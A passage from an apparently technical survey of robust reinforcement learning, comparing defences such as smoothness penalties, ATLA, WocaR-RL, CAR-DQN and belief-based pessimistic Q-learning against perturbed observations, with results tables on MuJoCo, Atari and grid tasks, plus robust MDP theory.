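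Both penalties require searching for the worst false observation. With PPO, ordinary gradient steps can't start this search from the true observation, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. One solution is to add random noise to each step, though this may miss the worst case. Another is convex relaxation, which computes bounds on the network's output that hold for every observation in B(s). Training then reduces an upper bound on the worst case, and this takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

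### What the penalty achieved

The table gives average scores without an attack, followed by scores under the most damaging of five attacks. The penalty results use the noisy search. Humanoid is a simulated human body whose observations contain 376 numbers. ε applies to observations after normalisation.

| Task | ε | Ordinary PPO | PPO with half its training steps attacked | PPO with smoothness penalty |
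|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The penalty helped on every task, but on Hopper the attack still cut the score by more than half. PPO's results vary a lot between runs, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per task, and the penalty's advantage persisted.

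On Atari games with ε = 1/255, the effect was larger. A DQN trained with the convex-relaxation penalty kept its perfect score in Pong under attack. In BankHeist, it scored 1,232 under attack, compared with 56 for an ordinary DQN. In Freeway, the penalty lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 30, but the attack then had no effect.

Convex relaxation can also certify individual actions, by proving that no observation in B(s) would change them. It certified every action in the Pong test games, but only 47.5% of actions in RoadRunner. Guaranteeing the total score is much harder, because each uncertified action may lead to different later states, so the number of possible games to check grows exponentially.

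### Why training on attacked observations often failed

Attacking the agent during training is the obvious defence and works well for image classifiers, but PPO agents trained this way barely learned the tasks in the table above. Agents with the smoothness penalty scored far more under attacks of the same size, so the low scores came from a failure to learn, not from attacks that made the tasks impossible.

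One problem was the choice of attack, which looked for the false observation to which PPO's critic gave the lowest value. Such an observation describes a state that would be bad to be in, but it doesn't necessarily lead the policy to take a bad action in the true state.

When Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) retested training on critic-based attacks in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the agents kept most of their normal performance on Hopper, scoring 2,755. But under the strongest attack they scored 291, compared with 636 for ordinary PPO. The agents were also less robust than ordinary PPO on Walker2d, slightly more robust on Ant and clearly more robust on HalfCheetah. The collapse evidently depended on the details of the set-up, but both studies found weak protection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the training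 attacks. They also argue that in Atari games the main fault lies in how the network processes the image, which a smoothness penalty addresses directly.

### Learning the attacker

A smooth network isn't always enough, because the policy itself can be fragile. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with a goal and several traps. The agent used a table of values instead of a network, so network error couldn't explain its failures. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one square repeatedly drove it into a trap, because its route left no room for errors about position.

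The best attack on a fixed policy is the solution to an ordinary MDP, so an attacker can learn it with PPO. The attacker sees the true state, outputs a change to the observation, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. It doesn't need access to the agent's network. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary PPO agent scored 7,117 without an attack, 489 under the strongest earlier attack, and −660 under the learned attack, which made it run backwards. On Walker2d, the agent trained with the smoothness penalty scored 3,668 under the strongest earlier attack but 2,908 under the learned one, so earlier tests had overstated how well the penalty protects the agent.

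Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) puts this attacker into the training loop:

1. Hold the attacker fixed and update the agent on a batch of attacked experience.
2. Hold the agent fixed and update the attacker on a batch of its own.
3. Repeat until training ends.

When the attacker is fixed, false observations follow fixed probabilities, so the agent faces a POMDP, where memory usually helps. On the grid, a policy with memory nearly eliminated the effect of the attack. ATLA therefore gives the agent a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next.

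The table gives scores without an attack and under the most damaging of six types of attack. Each entry is for the agent with median robustness out of 21.

| Task | ε | Ordinary PPO | Penalty only | ATLA, no memory | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
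| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination was the most robust on all four tasks, which supports the idea that the network and the policy are separate sources of weakness. ATLA without the penalty gave little protection on Ant. According to the accompanying text, ATLA without memory beat the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but in the published scores the penalty did better on both. Memory alone didn't help much either. An LSTM agent trained without attacks scored −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah.

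ATLA's main drawback is that its attacker needs its own experience from the environment. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) estimate that this roughly doubles the samples and computation required. They also found that an agent trained with a more advanced version of ATLA learned to hop on one leg in Walker2d, possibly because it had adapted too closely to one attacker.

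### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang and colleagues proposed WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL), which trains a second critic to predict the return under the worst attack. For each next state, the method works out which actions some false observation could trick the agent into taking. The target for the worst-case critic is then

reward + γ × lowest worst-case value among those actions

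Suppose the household robot drives from the hall to the kitchen and receives a reward of 0. In the kitchen, the worst-case critic gives 0.8 for cleaning and 0.3 for waiting. The target for driving there is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the robot would clean under every permitted false observation, but 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 if any of them would make it wait. The lower target reduces the estimated value of driving to the kitchen, even though nobody has attacked the robot.

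The policy learns to favour actions with high ordinary and worst-case values. This can change its route as well as its sensitivity to small errors. Liang and colleagues give the example of two paths home, one of which passes a bomb. The paths are equally good without an attack, but a slight mistake on the path near the bomb is fatal.

WocaR-RL also weights the smoothness penalty by how much the choice of action matters in each state, measured as the difference between the highest and lowest action values. In Pong, for example, the choice matters more when the ball is near the paddle.

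WocaR-RL's worst-case critic learns from data the agent has already collected, so the method doesn't need to train an attacker. On Walker2d, it scored 20% more under the strongest attack than the advanced version of ATLA, with about half the samples and running time. On BankHeist at ε = 3/255, it scored 754 under a strong learned attack, compared with 489 for the smoothness penalty. Training on Atari took about 18 hours, compared with 35 for the penalty. The method's main approximation, convex relaxation, makes it pessimistic because it may include actions that no false observation could cause, which lowers the worst-case estimate.

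### Largest errors instead of average errors

The three-room example suggests that robustness and ordinary performance conflict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that such conflicts are rare, because in most states the best action is the same throughout the perturbation set. If the adversary can only show observations that share the true state's best action, the ordinary optimal policy still chooses that action and so remains optimal under attack. An earlier version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), assumed that small perturbations leave the best action unchanged.

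This restriction excludes the three-room example, where the adversary can always report a room with a different best action. How much it excludes elsewhere depends on the task. If action values change smoothly from state to state, the best action can switch only at boundaries where two actions are equally good, and any such task that requires more than one action has these boundaries. The band of exceptional states around them is thin when ε is small, but a car choosing which side of an obstacle to pass may be inside it when its choice matters most.

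If the ordinary optimal policy is usually robust, trained agents must be fragile for another reason. Li and colleagues trace this fragility to the way DQN measures its errors. Ordinary training minimises the average error of the value estimates, which can be tiny even if a few estimates are badly wrong. Suppose one position reading in every hundred leads to the wrong action, and these readings are evenly spaced. The agent does well without an attack, but an adversary that can shift the reading by 50 places can always reach a bad one. Li and colleagues prove that in some tasks a small average error permits this kind of failure almost everywhere, while a small maximum error confines it to a narrow region.

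Their method, CAR-DQN, aims to reduce the maximum error. For each transition in a batch, it searches for the false observation that produces the largest TD error, then gives transitions with larger errors more weight. At the default setting, two transitions with errors of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. This weighting could backfire if the rewards were also noisy, because a transition with one very large false reward would get nearly all the weight in its batch. Kobayashi's method for reward noise, by contrast, is designed to dampen large TD errors.

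The table gives scores from Li and colleagues under an attack that takes ten gradient steps to find a damaging observation. All the robust methods in the table use convex relaxation or a version of it that takes less compute. RADIAL, from 2021, trains on computed bounds on the network's outputs. CAR-DQN was trained with perturbations of up to 1/255, so the two larger sizes in the table exceed any it was trained on.

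| Game | Method | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Ordinary DQN | 1,317 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | Smoothness penalty | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,209 | 1,030 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,346 | 1,093 |
| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,323 | 1,094 |
| BankHeist | CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,332 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | Ordinary DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
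| RoadRunner | Smoothness penalty | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| RoadRunner | WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |
| RoadRunner | CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

With perturbations of size 1/255, every robust method nearly eliminated the damage from attacks. CAR-DQN also had the highest scores without an attack, which fits the claim that robustness needn't reduce performance. With larger perturbations, the ranking depends on the game, and RADIAL was well ahead on RoadRunner.

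The ranking also differs between studies. Liang and colleagues found WocaR-DQN more robust than RADIAL on RoadRunner. Li and colleagues retrained WocaR-DQN because its official code set up the games differently, and their version did much worse than RADIAL. A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists generalisation, computing requirements and scalability as unsolved problems in research on such defences.

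### Attacks that leave the task learnable

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (January 2026) argue that when an agent trains on attacked observations, a single attack size is too strong in some states and too weak in others. An agent on open ground can lose nearly all its information and still recover, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes crossing practically impossible, so the agent never receives the rewards it needs to learn from. If there is a slightly longer way round, strong attacks near the bridge are useful because they teach the agent to take it. If the bridge is the only route, the attacks there have to be weaker.

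A reward-preserving attack must let a policy adapted to it keep at least a fraction α of the return that the worst attack would remove. Suppose the best achievable return after some action is 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst attack. With α = 0.6, the adapted policy must be able to earn at least 2 + 0.6 × (10 − 2) = 6.8. Setting α to 0 permits the worst attack, and setting it to 1 permits only attacks that a well-adapted agent can fully overcome.

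Nobody can compute the best adapted policy for a complex task, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the current policy instead. A critic predicts this copy's return for each of 40 attack sizes, and the method finds the largest size at which the predicted return still meets the threshold. It then draws the actual size at random, mostly from below that limit, so that the critic continues to train on a range of attacks.

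They tested this on HalfCheetah, starting from an agent already trained with SAC. Agents trained at one constant attack size were robust near that size but not at much larger or smaller ones. Training with random sizes gave broader protection. Agents trained with reward-preserving attacks at α = 0.6 scored higher than both, at every attack size tested and without an attack. The main comparison used three random seeds, covered only observation attacks, and didn't include the smoothness penalty, ATLA or WocaR-RL. It supports adjusting the attack size but doesn't show that the method beats the best alternatives.

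Unlike a fixed attack size, one set from the critic's predictions adjusts to what the agent can currently handle. The predictions control only the attacks, however, and they can become unreliable. As the policy changes, the critic is applied to situations it wasn't trained on, and the chosen attacks can shrink to nothing or jump to the maximum size. Schott and colleagues warn that the agent may then lose its robustness, or even its ability to do the task without an attack, so they retrain the critic throughout.

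## What protection from perturbed observations costs and where it fails

Most of the defences above teach a policy to choose safely from one observation at a time. An agent can also check each observation against what it has already seen and done. If the household robot was in the hall one step ago, an observation that places it somewhere it couldn't have reached must be false. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) builds a defence on this idea. The agent keeps a list, called its belief, of all the true states that fit its history, and takes the action with the best worst case over that list.

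### One step of belief tracking

In one example, an agent moves on a grid of five rows and five columns, numbered from 0, and loses 1 point with each step. It gains 10 points for reaching the gold in row 0, column 3, and loses 10 for reaching the bomb in row 4, column 3. Either one ends the episode. An attacker can report either the agent's true cell or a cell directly next to it. The agent knows the map and the limit on what the attacker can report.

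1. At the start, the belief contains all 25 cells.
2. The agent observes (2, 2). Only that cell and its four neighbours could have led to this report, so the belief shrinks to (2, 2), (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3).
3. The agent moves right, so it shifts every cell in the belief to the right: (2, 3), (1, 3), (3, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 4).
4. The agent observes (2, 4). The true cell must be (2, 4), (1, 4), (3, 4) or (2, 3). Only (2, 3) and (2, 4) are also in the belief, so the other two drop out.

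The agent now compares its actions in those two cells. With correct values, moving up is worth 9 from (2, 3) and 8 from (2, 4), while moving left is worth 7 and 8. The worst cases are 8 for up and 7 for left, so it moves up. In general, it picks the action a that maximises

min over m in the belief of Q(m, a)

Sun and Zheng also use this worst case in the training target. For each possible next action, they find the lowest value across the states that the agent might confuse with the true next state, then select the action for which this lowest value is highest. The target uses the value of that action instead of the highest next value. For large problems, a neural network with memory estimates the belief. For images, a diffusion model, a type of image generator, first cleans each observation.

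### Learning cautiously or deciding cautiously

Sun and Zheng's method uses the worst case in both learning and decisions, so their results don't show which one protects the agent. If the learning does, designers could train an agent cautiously and then deploy it with the ordinary decision rule, which takes the highest-valued action for the observed cell and needs less computation. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested this by training two Q-functions. Both learned from attacked episodes in which the agent acted cautiously, but one used the pessimistic target and the other the standard Q-learning target. They then tested each Q-function with both the cautious and the ordinary decision rule.

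They ran this on the grid above with 500 random seeds. Each seed had 2,000 episodes of standard Q-learning, then 500 of one of the two kinds of further training. The attackers were 21 trained neural networks. Episodes stopped after 1,000 steps, so an agent trapped in a loop scored about −1,000. The table gives mean returns. "Own attackers" are the three trained against that combination of Q-function and rule. The last column is the mean of each seed's lowest return, with or without an attacker.

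| Learning target | Decision rule | No attacker | Own attackers | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attacked training | Ordinary | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Cautious | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Ordinary | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Standard, attacked training | Ordinary | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Standard, attacked training | Cautious | −732 | −611 | −848 |

Cautious learning gave no protection without the cautious decision rule. In the last column, the cautious rule did better than the ordinary one on 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic Q-function and on 76.4% with the other Q-function. When both agents used the cautious rule, the one trained with the pessimistic target did better on 65.4% of seeds. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the decision rule.

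On this grid, the size of the effect depends heavily on the attackers. Fifteen of them saw the agent's true cell but not its belief. Against the worst of those, switching the Q-function with the standard target to the cautious rule raised its mean return from −950 to −543, and the pessimistic target added only 47 points more. The other six attackers also saw the belief, a kind of attack Sun and Zheng had left as an open problem, and did much more damage. The full method averaged −159 against its own attackers when they couldn't see the belief and −435 when they could. For the standard target with the cautious rule, the average fell from −352 to −611, no better than undefended Q-learning. In the table's last column, the cautious rule and the pessimistic target each add about 100 points, so the decision rule's lead is less clear there than in the win rates.

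The other two experiments support the conclusion more strongly. In a continuous version of the grid, the agent moved 0.5 per step and the attacker could shift each coordinate by up to 0.25. Over ten seeds, an attacker that searched for the most damaging observation reduced standard Q-learning's score to −20.8, while the full method scored 2.0. Venkatesh and colleagues then swapped the rules on five of the seeds. With the cautious rule, the pessimistic Q-function scored 0.8 and the standard one 1.9. With the ordinary rule, they scored −15.4 and −17.0, so the pessimistic target had no measurable benefit in this experiment.

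A weaker, standard attack that takes ten gradient steps would not have revealed the problem, because it left undefended Q-learning at 4.1, the same as without an attacker.

In CartPole, with episodes of up to 500 steps, Venkatesh and colleagues gave networks trained without attacks a more cautious decision rule and changed nothing else. The average score rose from 291 to 500 under random errors of up to 0.05, and from 300 to 500 under an attack that searched for harmful errors. Training on attacked data with the standard target and the ordinary rule gave worse scores, 131 and 134. In a test on two seeds, the cautious rule kept the full 500 against every constant error of up to 0.05 in the pole sensors, but when errors could reach 0.10, the worst one cut its score to 140.

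### The price of caution

Without an attacker, the full method averaged a return of −687 on the small grid, compared with 7 for standard Q-learning. In a log of 50 seeds, 69.7% of these episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit because the agent failed to finish, not because it hit the bomb, and this accounts for nearly all of the loss. Its Q-function was usually good enough, since the same function had a median return of 7 with the ordinary rule for choosing actions.

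The belief stayed too wide without an attacker, averaging 3.6 cells at the moment of decision, compared with 2.5 under attack. The worked example shows why accurate observations can be less useful here. Suppose the agent was in (2, 2), moved to (2, 3), and received an accurate second report. The cells that could have led to a report of (2, 3) are exactly the five already in the belief, so the agent can't rule any out. The false report of (2, 4) let it rule out three. An agent that doesn't know whether it is under attack therefore keeps allowing for several positions, some close to the bomb. On 268 of the 500 seeds, the full method did worse with no attacker than against any of the 21 attackers.

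Sun and Zheng had found a much smaller loss. Their agent scored 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong and 28.8 instead of 34 in Freeway. Venkatesh and colleagues think the losses differ because the errors differ in size relative to the map. An error of one cell is large on a 5-by-5 grid, whereas Sun and Zheng's grid test allowed errors of 0.1 to 0.5 on a 10-by-10 map. The newer experiments fit this explanation, since the loss was small on the continuous grid (3.7 instead of 4.1) and absent in CartPole, but nobody has tested a larger version of the tabular grid.

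The cautious rule also takes 6.8 times as long to compute on the tabular grid, 2.3 times as long on the continuous one and 34 times as long in CartPole. Even in CartPole, it takes only 1.14 milliseconds per decision, which would be fast enough for many robots. Cleaning the observations can take longer. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove noise from both observations and rewards, and reports running times of 209 to 222 milliseconds, compared with about 25 for plain SAC.

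An accurate model of the environment is a harder requirement to meet. In the continuous grid and CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues used the true equations of motion to guarantee that the belief contained the true state. When they tried a learned belief in CartPole, the cautious agent averaged 132 without an attacker and 11 against its own attacker. They suggest using the cautious rule only when the belief is wide or the best two actions are close in value, but they haven't tested this.

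### Errors outside the perturbation set

For images, these defences usually assume that an attacker can change each pixel only slightly. This assumption allows faint noise over the whole picture but not the removal of a pedestrian, which changes a few pixels a lot. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that change what an image means while keeping it realistic. One version alters the current scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other shows the agent a consistent but false history, in which the car has already passed the crossing.

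The table gives average scores over ten runs with an attack at every step. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scored 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in a driving simulator. DP-DQN is Sun and Zheng's method for images, and DMBP uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true observation from recent ones.

| Agent | Freeway, altered scene | Freeway, false history | Driving, altered scene | Driving, false history |
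|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Smoothness penalty | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In the driving simulator, three of the defended agents did worse than the undefended one under both attacks. In Freeway, the defences still helped somewhat, but a false history badly misled DP-DQN, which relies on its record of past observations. Ordinary pixel attacks had not exposed this weakness. Even with changes of up to 15/255 per pixel, DP-DQN scored at least 28.5 points in Freeway.

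These attacks assume an opponent who sees the true state in real time and knows the agent's policy and defences. They also leave evidence of tampering. Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between changing the meaning of an image, matching what the agent has already seen, and staying close to the truth, and no attack they examined did well on all three. If a pedestrian suddenly vanishes, the new image doesn't fit the earlier ones. If the attacker has built up a false history, a single trustworthy observation is enough to expose it.

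Errors can also stay within the usual limit at each step but follow a damaging pattern over time. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robots that had to keep a safety cost low, for example by staying out of a hazardous area. It used a linked attack, in which each error depends on the one before and the permitted change grows over time. The table shows average safety costs for an agent trained against unlinked attacks and for TCRL, which estimates the worst safety cost under linked attacks.

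| Task | Trained on unlinked attacks: unlinked test | Linked test | TCRL: unlinked test | Linked test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.58 | 25.32 | 15.56 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 4.58 | 29.32 | 6.62 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 2.74 | 2.80 | 7.58 | 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Linking the errors greatly raised the first agent's cost on the two ball tasks but made little difference on the two car tasks. On all four tasks, TCRL had the lowest cost under the linked attack, which it was designed to handle, but a higher cost than the other agent under the unlinked attack, which that agent was designed to handle.

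The linked attack probably wasn't the worst one either. It was meant to lower the reward as well as raise the cost, yet TCRL collected more reward under it than with no attack. If a policy has no memory, the most damaging choice at each step depends only on the current state, so an optimal unlinked attacker would already raise the cost at least as much as a linked one. The large costs on the ball tasks suggest that the first agent had trained against a weak attacker. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends stating exactly which changes were tested when claiming robustness, because withstanding one change to the observations doesn't ensure withstanding another.

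### What a certificate proves

Tests cover only the attacks tried, whereas a certificate is a proved lower limit on a policy's performance under every perturbation up to a stated size. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extended such certificates to objectives that account for bad outcomes as well as the average.

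The method adds random Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy acts. This blurs the difference between a true observation and a slightly false one. If an attacker shifts an observation by a distance of ε and the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability of any event can change by at most

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In CartPole, σ was 0.2. A shift of 0.1 can then change any probability by at most 0.20, so if returns run from 0 to 1, the expected return can't fall by more than 0.20. For a shift of 0.4, the figure is 0.68. For a shift of 1, it is 0.99, which leaves almost nothing to guarantee. Li and colleagues refine this idea with an optimisation that takes account of how the returns are distributed.

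The guarantee applies only to the policy with the added noise, and it holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty because it is calculated from a sample of simulated episodes. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker spends the whole budget on the first observation. They take this assumption from earlier certificates, one of which came with a proof that more general attackers can be reduced to this case when the noise is Gaussian.

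The budget is also smaller than it looks, because it covers the entire episode. Venkatesh and colleagues let their CartPole attacker change every number in the observation by up to 0.05 at every step. Over 500 steps, changing only one of those numbers by 0.05 each time adds up to about 1.1 in Euclidean norm, which exceeds the budgets of 0 to 1 that Li and colleagues tested.

To account for risk, they replace the average return with

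(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)]

where E is the average over episodes and β is negative. This is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so it penalises unpredictable returns. With β = −0.6, a policy that always returns 0.5 scores 0.5, while one that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability scores 0.43.

Policies trained with some risk aversion generally had higher guaranteed returns than policies trained only for the average return, especially with large budgets. This was true even when the certificate was for the average return. In the Lunar Lander task, the guaranteed return rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

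The simpler problem of deciding when to repair a machine that wears out suggests why. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so it often makes the same decision even if the wear sensor is slightly wrong. An agent that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

### When training observations are wrong too

Many of these defences need the true state during training. Sun and Zheng point out that agents trained with the smoothness penalty or WocaR-DQN choose actions from true states during training but from perturbed ones when deployed. Their own method chooses actions from perturbed observations in both cases, but it still computes its updates from the true state, as do Venkatesh and colleagues' agents. This is reasonable in a simulator, where the true state is always available, but a robot learning in the real world has only its sensor readings.

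Noisy observations can also damage a reward that is computed from them. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) trained an agent to navigate with 64 distance readings. One method it tested gives a reward when the Euclidean distance between the current readings and the goal's is below a threshold. If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, two sets of readings from the same place are about 11σ apart. The mildest noise in the experiment was enough to push this distance past the threshold, so the agent almost never received a reward, even at the goal.

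One possible remedy is distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the probability of different returns instead of only their average. C51, a common version, divides the range of returns into 51 bins. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* that this limits how strongly a false observation can affect the training loss. Suppose an ordinary learner predicts value as 2 times a single sensor reading x, and the correct value is 2. If noise changes x from 1 to 11, the prediction is 22 and the error is 20. The loss's sensitivity to x is the error times the weight, or 40. At x = 101 the sensitivity is 400, and it grows without limit as the noise increases. With 51 bins and weights no larger than 2, it cannot exceed 51 × 2 = 102, however large the noise.

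This is only a partial explanation, because the limit applies to how sensitive the loss is to the observation, not to the size of the weight updates. In this linear example, the updates still grow in proportion to x, though more slowly than with ordinary squared error, where they grow with x².

The distributional methods mostly did better in the experiments. The table gives each algorithm's final return after training with noisy or attacked observations, as a percentage of its return without noise or attacks. The ordinary learner is SAC on the two simulated robots, Ant and HumanoidStandup, and DQN elsewhere. QR-DQN is another distributional method, which predicts quantiles instead of bins.

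| Task | Observation error | Ordinary | C51 version | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Random, 0.05 | 44.2% | 67.0% | 54.5% |
| CartPole | Attack, 0.05 | 34.8% | 75.6% | 26.0% |
| Breakout | Random, 0.05 | about 0% | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Breakout | Attack, 0.001 | about 0% | 6.3% | 132.6% |
| Ant | Attack, 0.02 | about 0% | 74.0% | – |
| HumanoidStandup | Attack, 0.03 | 92.1% | 91.8% | – |

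The advantage was large on Ant and absent on HumanoidStandup at this error size. The better distributional method also varied by task. On Breakout under attack, C51 nearly failed, even though the bounded-sensitivity argument was derived for its kind of loss. QR-DQN did better under attack than without one. These results come from only three runs. More recently, *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) multiplied all of a simulated robot's observations by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 in each episode. Its distributional method matched or beat the alternatives, with the clearest gains on harder tasks.

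Studies disagree about whether noise does more harm during training or at test time. Gu and colleagues found that test-time noise did more harm to their running robot. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites an earlier cart-pole study that found the opposite, with training noise lowering performance at every level of test noise.

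In their own experiments, they trained SAC on three simulated bodies with controlled amounts of noise. Mild observation noise badly impaired learning on the two harder tasks, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. They suspected that the networks were fitting the noise in their earliest experience too closely, since random errors should largely average out if a learner gives early and late samples equal weight. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on both tasks, and on average its advantage over plain SAC grew with the observation noise. On the humanoid, however, the agents with and without resets ended up performing about equally at a noise level of 0.05. The experiments also didn't directly test whether early noise was the cause.

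Memory can sometimes restore information that the sensors never supplied, which resets can't do. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, trained a two-legged robot to dribble a football into a goal, although the robot often lost sight of the ball. A recurrent model kept an estimate of the situation and corrected it only when the robot could see the ball. After 30 minutes of real practice, the robot scored on 100% of attempts, compared with 0% for a policy without memory with the same amount of training.

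## Which uncertainties robustness guarantees cover

A policy can also fail because its designers had a wrong model of the environment, for instance one estimated from a few recorded trips. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. The robust MDP deals with this kind of error, and robustness guarantees are easiest to state exactly in this setting.

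Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, replaces the single transition distribution for each state s and action a with a set P(s, a) of possible ones. An imagined adversary sees the policy and picks the distributions that lower its return most. The best worst-case value of a state then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines a state's value through the values of the states that can follow it.

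Suppose the household robot can get from the hall to the kitchen by a wet shortcut in one step or by a dry route in two. Being in the kitchen is worth 1, and values are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. On the shortcut, the robot sometimes slides into the bathroom, where the floor is also wet and the worst-case value is 0.5. Past trips suggest that the shortcut works 90% of the time, so it is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.855, while the dry route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But if the true success rate could be as low as 70%, the shortcut's worst case is 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.765, and the robot should take the dry route.

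Repeating the update in every state makes the values converge to the correct ones, as it does for a fixed policy in the state-adversarial MDP. Iyengar also shows that the extra computation for some uncertainty sets is modest and typically grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

The designer has to choose the set of transition probabilities that the guarantee covers. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) derives this set from a record of past behaviour, so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The policy's expected return is then no lower than the worst case over the set, with at least that confidence, provided the environment doesn't change after the designer has collected the data.

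### When errors are linked

The worst-case Bellman equation lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action, so its choice for one state and action does not limit its choices for others. Researchers call this property rectangularity, and Iyengar argues that the equation gives the true worst case only if rectangularity holds.

Real errors are often linked. A small example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows what difference this makes. From a starting state, the agent moves to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, which gives 0, and then returns to the start. One action reaches the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, but the agent doesn't know p. The table shows the reward the agent can guarantee under three assumptions.

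| What the adversary may choose | Best policy | Guaranteed share of trips to the good state |
|---|---|---|
| A separate success rate, from 0 to 1, for each action | Any | None |
| One value of p, from 0 to 1, for both actions | Flip a fair coin | Half |
| p = 0 or p = 1, fixed for good | Try one action, then keep the one that works | Every trip after the first |

In the top row, the adversary sends both actions to the bad state, although in the example at least one of them must succeed half the time or more, so the policy guards against an environment that can't exist. In the bottom row, memory helps because a single trip reveals p. If the adversary could change p before every trip, the agent would be back to flipping a coin. Iyengar finds rectangularity especially troublesome in problems without a time limit, though the effects are not serious if the agent uses only policies that ignore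 the past.

The top row is an example of (s, a)-rectangularity, where the errors for each state-action pair vary independently. The middle row needs only s-rectangularity, where errors are independent between states, but the errors of different actions in the same state can depend on each other. A third version, r-rectangularity, builds the transitions from a limited number of shared features.

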